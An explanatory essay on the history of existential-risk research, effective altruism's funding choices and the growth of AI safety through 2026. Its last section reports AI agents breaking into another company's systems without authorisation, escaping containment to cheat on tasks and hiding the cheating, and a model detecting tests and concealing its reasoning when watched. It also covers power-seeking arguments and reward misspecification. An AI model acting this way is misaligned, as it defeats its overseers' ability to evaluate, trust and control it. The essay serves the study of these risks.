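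These numbers look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety, because humanity might fail to settle space at all. The comparison takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability of success, *T* the number of years that a successful civilisation would last, and *v* the value of each year. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *v* × *T*. A delay of *d* years costs *p* × *v* × *d*, while raising the probability of success by an amount Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *v* × *T*. Safety is therefore the better choice whenever

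Δ*p* × *T* > *p* × *d*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is 1 billion years and people can raise the probability by one percentage point, the left side is 10 million years. So a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gave. Even a reduction of one chance in a million would be worth a delay of a thousand years, which is longer than any government's decision about technology is likely to cause.

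The value of each year, *v*, no longer appears in the inequality, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether a star supports 10 billion people or 10²⁵ simulated minds. The enormous numbers matter only when someone compares the far future with something outside the calculation, such as feeding people who are hungry now. Later writers mostly used the phrase "astronomical waste" to make that comparison. According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, they usually mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from expanding late.

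The argument's utilitarian premises are the total view and impartiality, which gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. The settled galaxies and simulated minds come from transhumanism, and they make the number of possible future lives astronomical. Someone who accepts the total view but expects people to stay on Earth would still prefer safety to speed, because Parfit estimated that Earth would remain habitable for a billion years.

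Bostrom also considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. On that view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of about 6 billion lives, or 240 billion years of life in total. This loss is comparable with those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several.

Bostrom then returned to transhumanism. If people alive today have even a small chance of living for thousands or millions of years with the help of new technology, they have far more to lose from extinction than 40 years each. Transhumanism can therefore make survival an overriding concern without the total view. But it also weakens the case for delaying the technology, because about 150,000 people die every day.

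### Mailing lists and an Oxford institute

Much of this thinking began among enthusiasts for the technologies concerned. Bostrom joined an online community of transhumanists called the Extropians in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). In April 2001 he presented an early version of *Existential Risks* to members of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. He then asked for comments in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post on its website.

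Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, had left school as a teenager and taught himself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. He then began to fear that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and by 2005, when the institute started work in Silicon Valley, it was concentrating on that danger. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky for more on badly programmed superintelligence, and in the acknowledgments he thanks Brian Atkins, John Leslie and Peter Singer.

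Bostrom moved to Oxford and found a donor there. James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift it had received up to that time. A small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, with Bostrom as director. Anders Sandberg, another Swedish Extropian and one of Bostrom's first recruits, describes the institute's early years in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). For a time he and Bostrom rented rooms in Derek Parfit's house.

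The institute had funding for three years and only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and extinction was at first a smaller part of the institute's work. Sandberg admits that the researchers sometimes had to write about less relevant topics to pay the bills. They wound down the work on enhancement around 2010, when global catastrophes and AI seemed more important. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school stopped funding the institute directly in 2012. New donors kept it going until Oxford closed it in 2024.

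In November 2006 the institute helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about how to reason well. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote for it, and it led to the forum LessWrong. Beard and Torres associate the early effective altruism movement with *Overcoming Bias*, so some future donors and researchers had probably read about superintelligence there before they compared charities.

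Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) brought together a different group of contributors. Its title refers to a broader category than existential risk, so an expert on volcanoes could contribute without having an opinion about posthumans. The book divides risks into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts, with chapters on subjects such as asteroids, nuclear war and totalitarianism. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI and also spoke at a conference that the institute held the same year.

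### The price of asteroid defence

None of this work estimated what a donor's dollar would achieve. The judge and economist Richard Posner had taken a partial step in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by estimating harm in dollars. As Insurance Journal (2017) reports, he valued a human life at $2 million, so an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would do $3 quadrillion of damage. But this figure counts only the people killed and leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

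Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, included them. Jason Matheny, a public-health researcher, worked out the cost of each year of life gained, which is how health economists compare treatments. He appears to have been the first person to assess the prevention of extinction as a charity evaluator would. He chose asteroids as his example and made these assumptions:

- An asteroid large enough to cause extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is 1 in a million.
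- A system to detect and deflect asteroids would cost $20 billion and halve the risk for a century. It would therefore reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 2 million.
- Humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.

Dividing 1.6 × 10¹⁶ by 2 million gives an expected gain of 8 billion years of life. At a cost of $20 billion, that is $2.50 per year of life, while American health programmes commonly spent more than $100,000. Matheny was on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks. The foundation publicised the $2.50 figure and called the case for asteroid defence compelling.

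The price depends heavily on whose lives are counted and how far into the future. The second row below shows Matheny's own calculation for a much shorter future of 1,000 years. The third row applies the same method to the roughly 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, assuming each would have lost 40 years of life.

| Whose lives count | Years of life at stake | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people for 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | $2.50 |
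| 10 billion people for 1,000 years | 10¹³ | $4,000 |
| People alive in 2007 only | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | about $150,000 |

GiveWell estimates that preventing a death from malaria costs $3,500, or about $58 per year of life if the person lives another 60 years. On Matheny's main assumptions, asteroid defence saves more than 20 times as many years of life per dollar as handing out mosquito nets. If humanity has only 1,000 years left, nets save about 70 times as many as asteroid defence. The two are equal if humanity lasts for roughly 70,000 years. For a donor who counts only people already alive, asteroid defence costs somewhat more per year of life than American medicine and thousands of times more than nets.

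Matheny's future people are ordinary humans who stay on Earth, in numbers it might support, so his calculation does not rely on transhumanism. His result depends on the utilitarian step of counting people who would never exist if the asteroid struck, and on giving their lives full weight however late they come. An economist who discounted future years of life at 3 per cent a year would get a cost of about $120,000 per year of life saved, even if the impact were due tomorrow.

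Matheny's risk estimate may also have been too high, because one impact every 100 million years is a long-run average and astronomers had by then checked much of the sky. Reason's *It Came From Outer Space* reports that David Morrison told catastrophe researchers in Oxford that astronomers had found 80 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. None was close to the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. He also complained that NASA had spent only $4 million on the search and argued for a budget of half a billion. If cheap telescopes had already ruled out most of the danger, a $20 billion system would prevent less than Matheny assumed. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, later built on Matheny's estimate and sorted the asteroids by diameter.

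The risk from asteroids is unusually easy to estimate because astronomers can count craters and track the objects that might hit next. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered viruses or superintelligent machines. Researchers could apply Matheny's arithmetic to these dangers too, but they would have to use a guess instead of the kind of frequency he used for asteroids.

### Three waves of research

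Beard and Torres call this period the first of three waves in the study of existential risk. In their account, the first wave took its values from transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Its researchers usually traced the chain of events by which a single cause, such as an asteroid or a virus, could lead to catastrophe, then looked for a way to interrupt that chain. They were also fond of abstract arguments about humanity's place in time, such as Leslie's doomsday argument.

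The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009. It brought much more money, dropped the commitment to transhumanism and relied on expected value. Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to how disasters spread through connected systems, such as food supplies and the climate, and do not agree on one ethical theory. An early example is a 2014 paper in which Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined the study of existential risk with research on how much environmental change the planet can absorb.

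Beard and Torres think the first wave of existential risk research was held back by its values. Most people do not want to fill the universe with posthumans, so they were likely to find the subject absurd. The researchers also concentrated on a few technological dangers and had trouble working with outsiders.

This describes Bostrom's early papers well, but other work from the same years less well. Posner put a price on deaths, and many contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks* wrote about hazards they already studied for other reasons. Matheny's argument did not rely on posthumans, and he calculated expected years of life per dollar two years before Beard and Torres's second wave begins. Beard and Torres do say that the waves overlap and that many researchers moved between them without noticing much change in their thinking.

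## How effective altruists came to fund work on catastrophic risks, 2009 to 2017

While Bostrom was classifying the ways humanity could end, other people began to ask which charities save the most lives per dollar. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007. That year Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, to announce a society called Giving What We Can. He relaunched it in 2009 with William MacAskill, a graduate student. Members pledged at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best use it "to fight poverty in developing countries".

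MacAskill and another Oxford student, Ben Todd, started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice, naming it after the number of hours in a working life. Its best-known early suggestion was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, such as one in banking, and donating much of the salary. In February 2012, Ord, MacAskill, Michelle Hutchinson and Nick Beckstead launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took charge of both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

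GiveWell was known for recommending charities with proven results. In September 2011, backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, it started GiveWell Labs to look for unproven projects that could do an exceptional amount of good if they worked. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

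People from these groups met the rationalists, the readers of *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong, on one another's blogs and forums. Beckstead belonged to nearly all of these groups. He co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, in 2010. By the time of *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Muehlhauser, 2013), he had been research director of Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and he had just joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead also pointed forum readers to his conversation with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky about effective altruism and the long run.

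### Drift, or present from the start?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, argues that extinction was a concern of effective altruism (EA) from the beginning. She read more than 4,800 public documents and concluded that the leaders ran two versions of EA at once. The public version, about poverty, attracted recruits, while the core version, about AI and extinction, was for people already in the movement. Many journalists gave a different account when MacAskill published a book about the far future in 2022. They wrote that effective altruists began with bed nets, pushed their reasoning to an extreme and followed Silicon Valley's money towards AI.

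Her dates for Oxford are hard to dispute. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to make its first logo. Matheny, who estimated the cost of asteroid defence, also introduced Ord to the health measures he used for comparing charities. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and that the arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. That remark is consistent with both accounts, since individual members were moving towards a view that some of the founders already held.

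The claim that the leaders hid their interest in existential risk is weaker. The posts that Gleiberman quotes were public, and she herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". Peter Singer devoted the last chapter of a popular book on EA to existential risk in 2015, though he told readers to "never mind" if such discussions led in strange directions. But the leaders did promote poverty relief more, and people who joined to fund bed nets have a fair complaint about that. Beckstead talked to the press about poverty while he was writing a thesis about the far future. Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run an EA fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group put the long-term future first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

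Gleiberman's account fits Open Philanthropy much less well. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his views on the importance of AI risk and on the ideas and people of the EA community had shifted "fairly dramatically" over several years. The reviews Open Philanthropy published during those years show the same change. So the largest funder became concerned about extinction later than the founders in Oxford did. Around 2016 and 2017, the movement's leaders also began to endorse work on AI and existential risk more openly, and some members objected that the central organisations were dictating priorities.

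### The argument in 2013

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the thesis he wrote at Rutgers, gave the case for the far future at book length. In outline it runs:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things people could do now would improve the course of that future, in expectation, by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
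4. If steps 2 and 3 are right, what matters most from a global perspective is doing what is best for the general course of the future.

An improvement of one part in a million would be enough for step 3. Most of the ethical assumptions are in step 2, which assumes, roughly, that the value of history is the sum of the value of its periods, that a period with good lives in it is better than an empty one, that a period's value doesn't depend on when it occurs, and that a 1 per cent chance of something good is worth 1 per cent as much as the thing itself. The step fails on a person-affecting view, and also on the view that each extra period of flourishing adds less value than the one before. Beckstead spent a chapter arguing against each of these views.

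*Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an essay by Beckstead that won a competition at Bostrom's institute, argued that reducing existential risk is the top global priority if these assumptions hold. If they are "significantly relaxed", other priorities such as health in poor countries become more pressing. Beckstead had helped found an anti-poverty group in 2010, and a year later he thought the choice between fighting poverty and preventing extinction depended largely on ethical theory.

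Beckstead argued that people who aren't consequentialists should care about the far future too. He was measuring how good or bad outcomes are, and most deontologists give outcomes some weight. That is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his, because deontologists would have a strong reason to protect the far future that a promise or somebody's rights might still outweigh.

Beckstead also thought about the future more broadly than Bostrom did. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so a little later, but if the framers had written a different US Constitution, Americans might still be living under it. Beckstead called lasting differences like this "trajectory changes", and an existential catastrophe is the most extreme example. He thought preventing one was potentially the most attractive way to help the far future, because it works even if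 we know very little about what that future will be like, but better moral values or political institutions might matter as much. He also accepted the unwelcome conclusion that ending the suffering of animals on factory farms was much less important, compared with other things, than he had previously believed, because he thought it would do little to change the far future.

His last chapters deal with a problem he could not solve. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He called this fanaticism, and found that denying it contradicts other principles that seem obvious. He advised continuing to use the inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", which a grantmaker could reasonably find too vague.

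Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* in the same year. Its most quoted calculation needs no galaxies or simulated minds:

- If the Earth stays habitable for another billion (10⁹) years and supports at least a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life.
- At 100 years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
- Suppose someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸.
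- The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

The calculation's weak point is that it treats 10¹⁶, the number of people who *could* live, as the number to expect once this particular danger is removed. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, on why that matters. The Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, which implies that civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average. With Bostrom's billion people alive at a time, there would be only 10¹⁰ future lives, and the same tiny reduction in risk would save 100 of them. Shulman gave reasons to think the yearly risk would fall, and expected civilisation still to exist in a million years. Over that period, the reduction would save 100,000 lives.

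Bostrom again recommended maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. Beckstead's idea of trajectory changes already posed a problem for this rule, because a future can avoid disaster and still go much better or worse than it might have. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) extends this objection, arguing that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either very good or very poor, with little in between.

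### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

None of this told a donor how to choose between asteroids and viruses, or between either of them and malaria. For that, effective altruists use a test with three criteria, which 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. Other groups say importance and tractability for the first two. As a formula, the test multiplies three ratios:

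- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. In one invented example, a disease will kill 10 million people over the coming decades, and a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 10 billion people alive at mid-century. Both cause 10 million expected deaths. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

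| | Disease | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Current spending | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.02% | 2% |
| Lives saved by an extra $1 million | 200 | 200 |

Progress on the catastrophe is a hundred times harder, but work on it has only a hundredth of the money, so saving a life costs $5,000 in either cause. If another donor then gave $50 million to work on the catastrophe, the next $1 million spent there would save half as many people as before, assuming progress stayed as hard as it was.

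If future people count, the catastrophe puts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives at stake instead of 10 billion. That makes it a million times more important, and the extra $1 million saves 200 million lives. Moral theory affects the importance term in the formula, while tractability and neglectedness are matters of fact.

80,000 Hours argues that the case for reducing extinction risk is strong even without counting future people. It puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 3 per cent or more. In a population of 10 billion, that means at least 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause in that time. It also admits that people who study extinction tend to be those who already think it likely, so their estimates are probably too high.

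Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate in practice. Nobody has observed how much a given effort reduces the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, so any figure has to be a guess. A problem may also be neglected because sensible people looked at it and found nothing they could do.

### How Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy applied the same criteria without multiplying any numbers. It began in February 2014 with a brief review, based mainly on conversations with Shulman and with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The review found that the field was tiny. The largest groups working on catastrophic risks in general, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year. The review found no reliable estimate of the total danger and left open how much ethical weight the far future deserves.

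In June, Berger (2014) reviewed the risks one at a time in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He rated catastrophic risks as a group well on importance and on "crowdedness", meaning that they got relatively little attention, but badly on tractability, because a funder would struggle to know whether it was making any difference.

Berger first ranked natural risks below human-made ones. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years, so the natural danger is probably lower than 10 per cent per 10,000 years. This argument doesn't apply to atomic weapons or biotechnology, which are only decades old. He then ruled out volcanic eruptions because nobody could prevent them. Nuclear weapons were dangerous enough, but he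 ruled them out, along with climate change, because other donors already funded work on them. Foundations spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons, and American donors spent hundreds of millions on climate change.

That left three contenders, in this order:

1. Biosecurity combined a fairly likely near-term threat, natural pandemics, with a more speculative one from new biotechnology. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation in the field.
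2. Geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, received about $10 million a year worldwide for research and work on how to govern it.
3. Advanced AI came last, and the staff disagreed about it. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems, and Berger was inclined to defer to them.

Karnofsky added in a note that he thought AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes justified work on AI even if the work had a fairly low probability of achieving anything. This is the kind of expected value reasoning that Bostrom and Beckstead used, though Karnofsky didn't put a number on the stakes.

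Experts' opinions convinced Open Philanthropy that AI risk was important. In January 2015 two people represented it at a conference on AI held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies. The conference was followed by an open letter and $10 million from Elon Musk for research. Open Philanthropy (2015) considered the letter good evidence that a wide range of relevant experts thought the risks were real and worth preparing for. It now called AI "highly important", but still ranked biosecurity first, because the field was large and complicated enough to need a specialist and because preparing for ordinary pandemics would also help against engineered ones.

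By the formula, Musk's money should have made AI a worse cause for the next donor, and Open Philanthropy worried about that. But after looking into the institute's research programme, it decided there was a strong case for more funding and added about $1.2 million. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published that September, says the field was changing so fast that it might need a full-time specialist as well. In the same post, the staff regretted spending so long on this one grant when they could have been looking for someone to run biosecurity.

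By the end of 2015, Open Philanthropy had filled its biosecurity post, and Daniel Dewey had started work on AI for a trial period, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Geoengineering had become a lower priority because the field had few researchers to fund, and Open Philanthropy doubted whether it would be wise to create demand for more. Open Philanthropy's March 2016 web page *Global catastrophic risks* names only two focus areas, biosecurity and advanced AI.

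That year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced a larger bet on AI than on any other focus area. He credited AI with "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, planned at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform.

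Beckstead, who also worked on AI for Open Philanthropy, wrote in August 2015 that the danger to civilisation's long-term course was a major reason for its interest in catastrophic risks. Having chosen the field partly on this ethical ground, Open Philanthropy ranked the risks mostly by evidence about who else was funding work on them and what experts thought. Its opinion of AI changed a great deal between 2014 and 2016. The published reasons for the change were about computer scientists and included no new argument about the value of future people.

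### Worldview diversification

By then, Open Philanthropy was funding work on pandemics, superintelligent machines and the welfare of caged hens. A single ethical view would probably not recommend all three. Karnofsky defended the mixture in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, some moral and some factual, that favour one kind of giving. For instance, total utilitarianism combined with the argument of *Astronomical Waste* favours work on catastrophic risks.

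He began with the case against his own position, using chickens as the example. GiveWell's best charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages could spare 200 hens per dollar, and he imagined each hen living two years that were 25 per cent better. That is equivalent to 100 hen-years, at a cent each. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the charity. If chickens don't suffer in any way that matters, the campaigns do no good. The two do about equal good only if the value of a hen's year falls in a narrow range between these extremes. One worldview is therefore probably far better than the others, which seems to imply that a funder should put all its money into its best guess.

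Karnofsky's first reply was that money has diminishing returns. He guessed that for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a certain sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading ten such sums evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten on the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10. Spreading the money therefore does more good, even if the funder knows which worldview is best.

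The reply fails if the best worldview is far enough ahead. On these numbers, it is better to concentrate the money once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest, and counting Bostrom's future lives made the catastrophe in the table a million times more important. Karnofsky knew people who would put the far future first even if they were 99 per cent sure that the arguments for it were wrong. He disagreed with them and thought of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark" of expected value, though he conceded that he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model. A convinced total utilitarian would say that he had assumed the similarity in value that he needed for his conclusion.

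His second argument does not depend on the comparison. If people with different values made an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with vastly more money would spend some of it on what the others cared about most, up to the point of diminishing returns. Each person would give up perhaps half of the good they could do by their own values if they became rich, but would gain far more than that if someone else did. Philosophers call this veil-of-ignorance reasoning, and it treats moral theories more like parties to a fair bargain than like rival estimates of one quantity.

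There were also practical reasons to fund several fields. A funder with staff in each can move quickly if it changes its mind, and can be useful to donors who disagree with it. If it backs several long shots and none ever succeeds, it learns that something is wrong with its judgement. Karnofsky recommended the policy only for large funders, since a person giving $100,000 a year won't exhaust the good opportunities in any field and may as well choose one.

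He offered no rule for dividing the money. In practice, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until the returns seemed to fall sharply, and applied a lower standard to causes it thought especially promising or neglected.

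## AI safety separates into its own field, 2014 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's largest bet in 2016 was on reducing a danger from machines that nobody had yet built. Bostrom had made the case for taking that danger seriously in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that people may build systems that are more capable than themselves and have different goals. Such a system might seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and people would struggle to correct a system that had more power than they did.

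AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Effective altruists funded much of the field's early growth. By 2026, governments and well-known scientists had also become involved for their own reasons.

### The argument for AI as an existential risk

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument, restates them roughly as follows:

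1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to give such systems the right goals than to build ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people on a large scale.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
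6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every claim an 80 per cent chance should put the catastrophe at 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Giving each claim a 50 per cent chance yields 1.6 per cent, which is still above the 1 per cent that Bostrom thought would deserve serious attention.

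Giving a modern AI system the right goals is difficult because developers don't write them in line by line. They reward good behaviour in training, and the reward may not capture what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Another group trained an agent to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a similar mistake on a larger scale, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs on them.

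The claim about power comes from what Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually be more likely to reach it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. For the same reason, people might fail to correct a system with the wrong goal. It would have a reason to hide that goal, since its makers would retrain it if they knew.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of this mathematically in 2021. In a simple example, a machine can either shut itself down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that offers three others. If the values it places on the four outcomes are shuffled in every possible way, the outcome it values most is in the room in three quarters of the shuffles, and in those cases a far-sighted machine will stay on. They proved a general version, in which keeping options open is the best choice under most shuffles,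 and conjectured that capable systems would therefore tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

Only the last of Carlsmith's six claims is about ethics. Thorstad points out that people could deny it by arguing, like Narveson, that people who never exist lose nothing. That argument would work if humanity died out peacefully, but not if machines killed everyone, because the victims would be alive at the time.

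### Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking claim

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to pursue power so strongly, and give so little weight to anything else, that it would continue even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect this of a wide range of AI systems.

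He raises three objections to Turner's theorem. First, it is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and doesn't show that a machine would want to disempower humanity. A machine might keep its options open so that it could save the whales.

Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, the machine's favourite outcome is in Dreamland in three quarters of the shuffles. The same counting now suggests that most machines would enter Dreamland. If that seems wrong because a clever machine would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was also a poor guide to the machine's behaviour in the original argument.

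Thorstad's last objection is that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many crimes he could commit against her, so most ways of rearranging his preferences would make him a criminal. But it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes a machine's.

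Thorstad also thinks the examples of wrong goals depend on very simple systems. Language models understand a good deal about morality. He told one, GPT-4o, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It said no and explained why.

Part of Thorstad's objection can be answered in theory. He disputes the claim that a wide range of systems with wrong goals would seek power, whereas Carlsmith claimed only that some would. A few might be enough to cause a catastrophe if they were capable and hard to stop. But a defender of Carlsmith's argument would still have to explain how those few would acquire such extreme goals.

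The better reply is what AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, have done since. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform, without authorisation. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had recently acted against instructions, escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

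Unlike the simple systems that hunted for keys, these agents could presumably have explained, if asked beforehand, why it is wrong to break into another company's computers. GPT-4o's answer about tumours is evidence of how a model responds to a hypothetical case, but such responses now look like a weak guide to what an agent will do when it has a task to finish. The agents also took unauthorised access because it helped them do something else, as instrumental convergence predicts.

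But cheating on a task falls far short of disempowering humanity, so the incidents do not establish the extreme claim that Thorstad attacks. Some may have a milder explanation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that when its own AI did some hacking, it thought it was in a simulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that some commentators doubt this.

Good behaviour has also become weaker evidence of good goals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. These findings don't prove that Astra has bad goals, but they mean that people can no longer settle the question by asking the model, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o. His criticism of the theorem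 still seems right insofar as the theorem can't predict what any particular system will do, but his reassurance about language models is much less convincing now.

### Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and governance

Researchers broke the general worry into smaller questions, which different people could work on without settling the whole argument.

Alignment researchers study how to give an AI system the goals its developers intend and how to make it keep those goals in new situations. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to invent. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This can fail because people may prefer an answer that only looks good. AI companies employ many alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Carlsmith went there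 to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Outside the companies, a new organisation called Resolution is trying to combine theory with AI systems that do alignment research. It had nearly 30 staff within a couple of months and raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the theory of alignment long before there were language models. By 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

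Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. If they could read a model's goals, it would matter much less whether the model told the truth about them. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified features that people could understand inside one of its Claude models. Thorstad cites this as an advance but notes that even current systems remain hard to interpret.

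Evaluators test what a model can do and tends to do, ideally before its release. METR and Apollo Research do this as independent groups, and the UK AI Security Institute does it for the British government. METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested is an especially serious problem for evaluators. According to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview about that year's International AI Safety Report, the report's 100 contributors warned that this ability was making pre-release testing harder. They also warned that AI's growing scientific abilities had heightened the threat of new biological weapons.

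Governance specialists ask what rules AI developers should follow and who should enforce them. Groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project campaign for state laws, and California now requires the largest companies to report how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a draft bill in Congress would give the US government's AI testing centre $100 million a year and make leading developers hire licensed auditors. It would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, and safety advocates disagreed about whether the trade was worth it.

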